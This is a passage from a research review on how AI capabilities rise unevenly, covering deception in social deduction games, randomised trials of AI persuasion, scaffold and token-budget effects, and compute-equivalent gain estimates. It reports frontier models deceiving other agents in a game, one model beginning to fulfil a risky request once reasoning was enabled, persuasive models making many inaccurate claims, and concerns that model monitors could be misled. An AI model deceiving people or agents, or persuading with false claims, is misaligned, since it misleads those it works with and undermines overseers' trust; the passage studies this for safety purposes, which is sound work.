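Several teams in MINDGAMES reported that their models were reluctant to tell explicit lies when playing as Mafia, and the paper links this to training that rewards truthfulness. An impostor that refuses to lie will lose games even if it could lie well, so a higher deception rating could mean that a model is better at deceiving or that it is more willing to lie.

Turning reasoning on can also change what a model is willing to do. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes a user asking Qwen3-4B for a risky trading strategy that ignores the dangers. The model refuses with thinking off, but starts working out how to fulfil the request with thinking on. This is a single example, but the same could happen when a model decides whether to lie in a game. If it did, researchers using even the strongest design would mistake a change in willingness for a change in skill.

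In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) studied willingness more directly, using a game where nobody has a deceptive role. Four agents choose between four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone and 1 point each to two agents who share. An agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent secretly learns which room that is and can warn the others or keep quiet.

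Across eight frontier models, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of games, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Grok usually stayed silent, which counts as deception under the broad definition used. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent. Deception helped the informed agent little. It got a food room to itself in 91% of games, and that rate varied little with how it behaved.

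More capable models in the same family were not more honest. GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model in its family, deceived in 90% of games, compared with 6% for Terra, one tier below. Casey and colleagues relate this to Taylor and Bergen's finding that models with stronger reasoning showed more misrepresentation. Capability tiers differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

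Telling all the agents that one of them knew the death room had a much larger effect. Sol's rate fell from 90% to zero, and deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, though the models had the same skills in both versions. The change also made some deception more explicit. The number of games with false statements about the rooms or the speaker's knowledge rose from 1 to 42, mostly because informed agents denied knowing anything when the others asked.

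The researchers could also make a model less willing to deceive by changing the model itself. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B deceived in 86% of games. Pushing its internal activity strongly towards honesty reduced this to zero, and a small amount of honesty training reduced it to 6%. Both altered versions still made valid moves, but they got a food room to themselves much less often. Casey and colleagues think this was because the altered versions were more honest, but can't rule out some loss of ability.

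A model's willingness to distrust others can also distort measures of how well it detects deception. Some models often doubted honest warnings in this game, and agents that voiced doubt entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. A model that distrusts everyone will catch more liars but also reject honest help, so a fair test of detection has to count both the lies a model believes and the honest statements it rejects.

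For deception, researchers could separately record how often a model tries to mislead and how often it succeeds when it tries. A model that tries in half its games and always succeeds has the same overall rate of successful deception as one that always tries and succeeds half the time. The two measures are still not fully independent, because a cautious model may lie only when lying is easy.

### Do the skills rise together?

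The evidence suggests that the gains are uneven. Reasoning models win more often as impostors, but nobody has shown that they improve as much at detecting lies, and in the one roughly matched pair with separate scores, the reasoning model was worse at naming its opponents. The evidence on planning is the thinnest, because most of these studies don't measure it separately from the result of the game. The two DeepSeek models scored almost equally on strategy, but each question tested a single decision rather than a long plan.

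If the gap between deceiving and detecting deception is real, it matters for safety even if planning and persuasion improve together. Developers increasingly use models to monitor other models, and this monitoring would become less reliable if models got better at misleading but no better at noticing deception. However, a monitor can read the full record of what an agent did, which a crewmate cannot. QUACK's program used that record to detect lies that whole crews of frontier models failed to act on.

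These games are also an indirect measure of persuasion, because the impostors had to convince other language models. Those models can be swayed by things that wouldn't persuade a person, and they may miss things a person would notice.

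## Trials with human participants: what makes models more persuasive

Trials with people measure directly whether a model changes human opinions or actions. Researchers can also vary one thing at a time, such as the model's size or its instructions, to see what makes it more persuasive.

### How a trial measures persuasion

Researchers randomly assign participants to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, which might chat with a model about something unrelated. Suppose both groups start with an average agreement of 50 out of 100 and finish at 61 and 51. The effect is 10 percentage points rather than 11, because the control group moved one point without any persuasion.

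Some trials instead count how many participants end up on the model's side of an argument. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) did this for arguments about US policy. A 10-point effect there means that ten more people in every hundred ended up on the model's side, which could happen even if each of them moved only slightly. These percentage points aren't comparable with those that measure how far people moved.

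### Size, training, instructions and personal data

The earlier GPT-4o comparison comes from the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

To isolate the effect of size, the team gave open-weight models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters the same training in ordinary dialogue. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.83 points. The largest of these models used about 5,000 times more compute than the smallest, so the predicted difference between them is large, at nearly 7 points. But among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, a tenfold increase added only 0.32 points, and the true figure could easily be zero.

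The team then tried two ways to make models more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier trial. This made the models' claims more accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

The second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. The paper calls this post-training, but the method leaves the persuading model's weights unchanged, so it is a use of inference-time compute. A persuader can't make many attempts on the same voter, and this method avoids that limit by making the attempts before the voter sees a reply.

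The table shows the gains in percentage points. Most of the starting effects come from the version that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*.

| Change | Starting effect | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more pretraining compute (all models) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward-model selection, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward-model selection, developers' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
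| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Using a reward model to select replies raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This method may have helped developers' models less because those models' replies were more alike, leaving less to select from.

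The most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to provide facts and evidence. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible worked better than two methods from research on human persuasion: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views. Personalisation, which gave models information such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, never added more than one point.

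### More claims, less accuracy

The team also counted the factual claims in each conversation and used a model with web search to check them. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the explainable differences between conditions, and 75% among developers' own models.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The newer post-training also lowered the share of accurate claims by about 12.5 percentage points compared with the older version.

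False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Models probably start making false claims when they try to produce so many facts that they run out of well-supported ones.

The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and selection moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They made 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% of these were inaccurate.

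Two trials by Chen and colleagues, with 19,145 participants in total, complicate this account. They compared the same fact-based prompt with a plain instruction to persuade. The table shows how many more people per hundred ended up agreeing with the model in the second trial.

| Model | Plain prompt | Fact-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
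| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranks first with one prompt and last with the fact-based prompt. These estimates are imprecise, but GPT-4.1 also did worse with the fact-based prompt in the first trial. Chen and colleagues also found no link between how far a conversation changed people's minds and how much it relied on sources and numbers. That analysis was correlational, because the models chose their own tactics. Still, a developer who tests a model with a single prompt could badly underestimate how persuasive it is.

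### Comparison with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with competitive debaters and with canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and could win up to £1,000. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a model.

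| Human persuaders | Their effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive.

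The researchers used released models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, without training them to persuade, and gave them the fact-based prompt from the 2025 trials. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

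The limit also cut the models' claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the team attributes much of the models' advantage to the number of claims. But the coached debaters, who made only about 4 or 5 claims per conversation, were just as persuasive as the limited models, so something other than the number of claims must have helped the debaters. Because the limit changed both length and speed, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

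The chat software put people at some disadvantage because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply. Typing speed would also matter much less in a spoken conversation. In *This House Debates AI*, where independent raters judged 100 formal debates, the older Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% against 20 experienced debaters. Winning a debate isn't the same as changing someone's mind, so the two results don't show how much models have improved.

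In a final trial, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

Five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

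### Changing minds and prompting action

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one trial and 19.7 in another.

The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation was 0.05. With so few combinations, the trial could have missed a moderate correlation, but the second trial, which compared eight strategies, also found no clear link. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the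 strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points.

The models changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but gained signatures mostly among people who did. Persuasion may need at least two thresholds, because a large improvement in a model's ability to win over opponents might add little to its ability to get supporters to act.

### Does reasoning make a model more persuasive?

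There appears to be no published trial in which people talk with the same model both with and without reasoning. The closest comparison, *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), switches reasoning on and off in the persuading model, but its listeners are also models.

A trial with people would need to hide the chain of thought in both conditions. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) varied how much of an AI's reasoning participants saw before making a hiring decision, and reports that seeing it increased trust. A model could therefore become more persuasive because people saw its reasoning, even if its arguments were no better.

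The indirect evidence doesn't point to a large effect. In Chen and colleagues' first trial, GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, had an effect of 17.1 points with the plain prompt and 12.7 with the fact-based prompt. In the second trial, GPT-5 had effects of 20.4 and 11.0 points with the same prompts. The trials also differed in other ways, since models in the second always argued against the participant's existing view. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in the second trial, although xAI had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

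The models that beat the debaters replied in under a second, which leaves little time for a long chain of thought. So their advantage probably didn't come from reasoning at run time, though earlier reasoning training could still have improved their answers.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that models can persuade people without planning around what those people believe and want. In its experiment, o3 and human persuaders tried to get people to choose a particular policy. The experiment was small, with 184 usable conversations.

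### Separate methods and separate dates

Developers can make a model more persuasive without improving its planning or situational awareness. One way is to change the prompt, which takes almost no effort. Another is to use a reward model, which can make a small open-weight model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The reward model needs tens of thousands of conversations with people, which are much harder to collect than mathematics problems with known answers.

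Developers may therefore reach the same level of persuasion at very different times. In the 2025 trials, the newer version of GPT-4o had a larger effect (11.8 points) than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although those two models were probably much bigger. If persuasion depends this much on post-training and prompting, the date when a developer's models reach a given level of persuasion is weak evidence of when they will reach a given level of planning.

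One could reply that the claims a model makes connect its persuasiveness to its other abilities. A model that reasons well can find more arguments, and one that can search the web can find more facts, so the same improvement in reasoning or search might improve research, planning and persuasion together.

This probably happens to some extent, but the trials suggest two limits. First, extra claims seem to have diminishing returns. In the expert trials, going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with about 4 more points of persuasion. If persuasion keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of claims, another 4 points would take about 114 claims in one conversation, more than most people would want to read. Second, the main benefit to expect from search is better facts, and accuracy didn't make the models more persuasive. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.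 Accuracy might matter more outside a trial, where people have time to check claims and opponents can respond.

Over longer periods, persuasion could be much more closely connected to planning. All of these trials tested short conversations, and the effects on opinion mostly faded within months. To keep someone persuaded, a model might have to talk to them several times, and persuasion across several conversations depends on planning.

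## Changing only the scaffold or the inference budget

A model that persuades someone over several conversations has to remember the earlier ones. Its weights don't change between conversations, so the memory has to come from a scaffold. Researchers can look for latent capability by keeping the weights fixed, changing the tools, memory, control loop or token budget, and measuring how much the system improves.

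The meaning of a gain from a new scaffold depends on what the scaffold added, because the scaffold itself may supply the skill, as a dictionary pasted into the prompt can supply a translation. Earlier training may also have prepared the model for one scaffold but not another.

### What a scaffold contains

*HarnessCompass* (2026), which automatically improves the harness around a fixed model, divides a harness into seven kinds of component.

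| Component | What it gives the model |
|---|---|
| Tools | Ways to act, such as running code or searching the web |
| Middleware | Code that runs between the model's steps, for example to stop it from submitting unfinished work |
| Sub-agents | Extra model instances that handle part of a task with a fresh context |
| System prompt | Standing instructions |
| Tool descriptions | Guidance on when and how to use each tool |
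| Skills | Written procedures to consult when a task needs them |
| Memory | Notes from earlier steps or tasks |

A control loop connects these parts. In the simplest common version, called ReAct, the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. METR (2026) also uses a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before each action, one sub-agent advises on strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated one.

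*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed parts from the harnesses of two small models to see which ones mattered. Stored lessons and specially made tools contributed the most, while most rules that checked or blocked the agent's actions made no measurable difference. The parts also depended on each other. In one model's harness, a ledger helped only when a file of lessons was there too. Researchers therefore can't work out what a scaffold adds by measuring each part alone and summing the results.

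### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores on games that are not openly available were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

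The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can still use its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
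| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. At the lowest setting there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so compaction may account for much of that gain. We can't tell from this comparison, because the harnesses differ both in compaction and in whether they keep hidden reasoning. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

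ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the comparable one because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve the games. The Provider Adapter result measures how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed for it. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

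OpenAI had already tried the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters.

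OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show a difference in the same direction. A more important caveat is that OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so the Standard harness tests them under conditions that differ from their training. Part of the gap may come from that mismatch.

This is still good evidence of latent ability, because better memory doesn't provide a strategy for winning an unfamiliar game. It also shows how much the date assigned to a capability can depend on the harness. If the threshold for planning were 90% on this benchmark, Astra would have met it on release with one harness but not the other.

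In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs that found routes and predicted where the guards would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### Do scaffold gains shrink as models improve?

If developers train models to do what a scaffold used to do, the scaffold should become less useful. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used the software benchmark SWE-bench to compare the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the strongest agent in any outside developer's scaffold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the largest gap in late 2024, when better scaffolding raised average success by almost 40%. The gap has since shown signs of narrowing. AISI cautions that the benchmark may be getting too easy, or that scaffold developers may not have caught up with the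 newest models.

Published scores show a similar narrowing. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o solves between 23.2% and 38.8% of software problems depending on the scaffold, a spread of 15.6 points, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solve between 73.2% and 77.6%, a spread of 4.4. But strong models have fewer failures left to fix. Compared with the worst scaffold, the best one removes about 20% of GPT-4o's failures and about 16% of Claude's, so the relative benefit is nearly the same. The Claude range also mixes two models, which could account for some of the difference.

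METR compared scaffolds using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, did not beat METR's general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, though many people had expected them to. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of samples, about what one would expect if the two were equal. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of samples. However, Claude Code and Codex are mostly meant for work with a person who checks in now and then, and METR's agents worked alone.

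On some other tasks, more capable models gain more from their scaffold. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes an experiment by Starace on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. At the harder level, the most capable model gained the most, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffold. Hu and colleagues found that gains from the scaffold shrank with capability when models repaired specific software faults and grew when they did open-ended work on a codebase.

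The purpose of a component probably explains part of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this to show that a harness's assumptions about a model's weaknesses can become outdated. A component that makes up for a weakness loses its value once training removes the weakness. Training can't replace memory of earlier work in the same way, because a model can't recall a game that its harness has deleted.

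### Larger token budgets

Developers can also keep the scaffold fixed and let the model work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using one simple scaffold, compaction and up to 999 submissions per attempt. They told the model whether each submission was correct in one condition and only acknowledged the submission in the other.

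For tasks that an attempt either solves or doesn't, their success curve is

S(t) = (number of attempts solved within t tokens) / (total number of attempts)

Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Three attempts reach a correct answer, after 0.8, 3 and 9 million tokens, and the other two never do. The success rate is 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens would find the same model much weaker than one who allows 10 million.

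The table shows the average gain for six models when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the study's limit.

| Benchmark | Tokens per attempt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 |
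| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The usual budgets in software were already large, so the small gains there don't show that tokens are unimportant. METR likewise found that Opus 4.5's time horizon barely changed when its budget rose from 8 million tokens to 32 million. The clearest exception is HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

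Letting models submit again improved scores on all five benchmarks, including HealthBench. But the study scored only the best submission, and on HealthBench models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when models were told whether they were right and 9.3 without that feedback. As with pass@k, extra attempts help much more if something can pick out the correct one.

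Each doubling of the inference budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Newer models benefit more from larger budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models complete cyber tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long at the same rate with 50 million.

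The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster. As a hypothetical example, a horizon that doubles every eight months at the small budget would double every five months at the large one. Two thresholds three doublings apart would then be 15 months apart instead of 24. A larger token budget can therefore shorten the measured time between two abilities, even if the models are the same.

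AISI finds the strongest gains where agents can check their own work, as in code, cybersecurity and mathematics. This favours planning over persuasion, since a model can test its own program by running it but can't test an argument on a voter beforehand.

### Scaffolds for social games

Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, built a scaffold called GRAIL for the good side in Avalon. Suppose two of five players are evil and two quests have failed, one with Alice and Bob and one with Carol and Dave. Each failed team must include an evil player, which accounts for both, so Eve is good. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 couldn't work this out, which is why a scaffold might help.

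GRAIL uses a factor graph for this part, a network of probabilities that links each player's hidden role to the teams, votes and quest results. The graph also enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil. A small neural network, trained on more than 100,000 recorded games, estimates how suspicious each pattern of play is. The language model reads the discussion and outputs only whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. A fixed procedure then approves a team if every member is more likely to be good than evil.

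GRAIL running on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, won more games than an agent running on the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. In a separate comparison, GRAIL with GPT-4.1 won 75% of its games and the full DeepSeek-R1 won 71%, but with only 20 games per pairing, that difference means little. GRAIL also generated less than a tenth as many tokens.

The researchers then put three copies of GRAIL and one human on a team against two novice humans playing the evil role. Teams with GRAIL won 67% of 15 games, and teams with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini won 27% of another 15. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

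GRAIL improves a social skill without any change to the language model, but it isn't good evidence that the skill was latent in the model. GRAIL still won 75% of games with the 8-billion-parameter Llama when the researchers ignored the language model's opinions about the players, because the graph, which was trained for the task, did most of the detective work. GRAIL also plays only the good side, and Rahimirad and colleagues say it often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively. The scaffold therefore improved detection more than persuasion, while reasoning models seem to show the opposite pattern in Among Us.

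*Lies We Can See* tested how scaffold components affect impostors in a version of Among Us set in the 3D world of Minecraft, where they can deceive through actions as well as words. The impostors' planning, reflection, memory and prompt each had two settings, and the researchers tested every combination across 192 games. For each component, the table shows the setting with which impostors won more often and the deception that became more common with it.

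| Component | Setting with more wins | Deception that became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A long-term strategy as well as step-by-step choices | False accusations, invented eyewitness reports and support for each other's lies |
| Reflection | A review after each meeting, with stored lessons | Stalking, killing with witnesses in mind, fleeing and leaving bodies unreported |
| Memory | A plain record of recent steps instead of updated beliefs about each player | The same physical deception |
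| Prompt | Rules and role only, without examples of deceptive tactics | The same physical deception |

The planning result suggests that a scaffold built for one ability can affect another. An impostor with a long-term strategy may decide early whom to blame and then invent evidence against that player. But long-term planning and reflection each raised the win rate by only about 9 percentage points, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in ten. Memory and prompt had even weaker effects.

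Basic information about where players were mattered much more. When impostors saw only what was in front of them, they killed nobody in ten games, so the researchers gave all players a full map with everyone's last known position. Changing how the crew's scaffold combined memory and planning cut the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25% with GPT-4.1-mini, but raised it from 44% to 52% with a Qwen model.

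### What a scaffold tells the model about its situation

A scaffold can also change how well a model understands its circumstances. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, many runs ended with a short report to a nonexistent user, including offers to do more work. METR's researcher saw this as a sign of somewhat poor situational awareness, since GPT-5 didn't seem to realise it was in a fully automated evaluation. Codex is made for conversations with programmers, so its instructions may have encouraged the mistake.

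Other scaffold details give a model accurate information. METR added messages that told its agents how many tokens they had left, so they could fit their work to the budget. But a model can respond badly to such information. Sonnet 4.5 finished early as it neared its context limit, which made its work worse.

These observations come from tests of other abilities. None of the scaffold comparisons measured whether a model gets better at telling a test from real use when it has more tools, memory or thinking time. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same mix of test and real transcripts in several scaffolds and at several token budgets.

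## Estimates in units of training compute: how uneven the gains are

Gains from a new scaffold or a larger token budget are measured in benchmark points, which aren't comparable between benchmarks. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from the threshold model avoids this problem by expressing each improvement as a multiple of training compute.

In the published estimates, gains from the same method often differ by a factor of ten or more between tasks. This matters because a method that gave similar gains on very different tasks could advance several abilities at once. None of the estimates covers situational awareness or persuasion.

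### From a score to a multiple of compute

Researchers start with scores from models of one family that used different amounts of training compute, and fit a curve through them. Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling, so a common choice is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which the score reaches 50%, and k sets how steeply the score rises. The researchers then find the compute C′ at which the curve reaches the enhanced model's score, and divide it by the compute C that the model actually used:

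CEG = C′ / C

Suppose m is 25 and k is 1.5. A model trained with 10^24.5 FLOP scores 32%, and reasoning training raises this to 60%. The curve reaches 60% at x = 25 + ln(0.6/0.4)/1.5, or about 25.27. The gain is therefore 10^(25.27 − 24.5), or about 5.9x.

The estimated gain depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the enhanced model had scored 90%, the gain would be about 92x, and at 95% it would be about 290x, so five points near the ceiling more than triple the estimate. The slope matters even more. On a benchmark where larger models do only slightly better, with k at 0.5, the same rise from 32% to 60% would count as roughly 200x. Davidson and colleagues warn that a very high gain may just mean that extra training compute does little for that task.

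When there are too few models to fit a curve, researchers can still estimate a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions. GPT-3 had used about 20 times more training compute, so the gain on those questions was more than 20x.

### The spread in 2023

Davidson and colleagues applied this method to results published before reasoning models appeared. The table shows how much the gain from a single technique could vary.

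| Method | Larger gains | Smaller gains |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (training on instructions and human preferences) | Over 3,900x on following instructions | None on many language benchmarks |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Over 67x on mathematics | About 5x on science and technical subjects |
| Toolformer | Over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | None on translation |
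| Retrieving similar text from a database | 43x on one text-prediction dataset | Almost none on two others |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26x on a set of language tasks | About 2x on two other benchmarks |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9x on many benchmarks | Less on others |

The 3,900x estimate for InstructGPT is the product of a 30x gain from imitating good answers and a further 130x gain from learning human preferences. Davidson and colleagues consider it too optimistic because it measures how often human raters preferred the model's replies, which is also what the training optimised. Even if the true figure were much smaller, there would still be a wide gap between the gain in following instructions and the lack of improvement on many benchmarks.

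The labels in the second row are a little misleading, because the 5x group includes GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and the larger gain came on the hardest problems. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line instead of using a lower bound, they estimated a gain of 1,700x for competition mathematics, or 1,200,000x with a majority vote among many answers. They found some of these numbers implausible. The estimates are better evidence that the gains were uneven than of how large any one gain was.

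A second calculation for chain-of-thought prompting, using data from newer models, gave gains of only 1.2x to 2x on seven of eight datasets. The earlier comparison had used a very large model trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and so inflated the gain. The newer tasks were also less mathematical. On the eighth dataset, Aqua, the prompt raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points, but the formula gave 0.05x, which would mean the prompt did harm. The formula failed because the larger model did worse than the smaller one without the prompt, so accuracy appeared to fall as compute rose.

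The estimates for techniques closest to planning are among the weakest. An agent scaffold called LATS, which explores several courses of action and learns from its failures, scored 39 points higher than a simpler agent on a question-answering benchmark. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, which was trained with perhaps a tenth of the compute. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, LATS's gain is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400, but this trend is based on only two models.

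Some gains also have no effect on when leading models first acquire an ability. Orca, a small model trained to imitate detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had a gain on a range of benchmarks equivalent to about 10x more training compute. This method needs a stronger model to imitate, so it helps weaker models catch up without advancing the best ones.

### Reasoning models

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gain from early reasoning models. It fitted a sigmoid to scores from OpenAI's GPT series and compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, the gain for o1 at its high reasoning setting was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 9. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training added less than 20% to the model's training compute.

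Epoch AI found similar results for Anthropic's models when it treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Across both companies' models, the gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. With up to 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, as on GPQA Diamond. At the growth rate in the threshold model's invented example, that fourfold difference equals about ten months of pretraining.

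The pattern also differed between companies. OpenAI's reasoning models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, another competition benchmark, while the Claude models gained more on MATH. Reasoning training therefore does not always produce the largest gains on the same benchmarks, even within mathematics.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could divide its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet into two steps. The step from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking measures the effect of training, and turning extended thinking on measures the effect of longer thinking. The two steps contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a 10x gain means about 3.2x from each step, not 5x.

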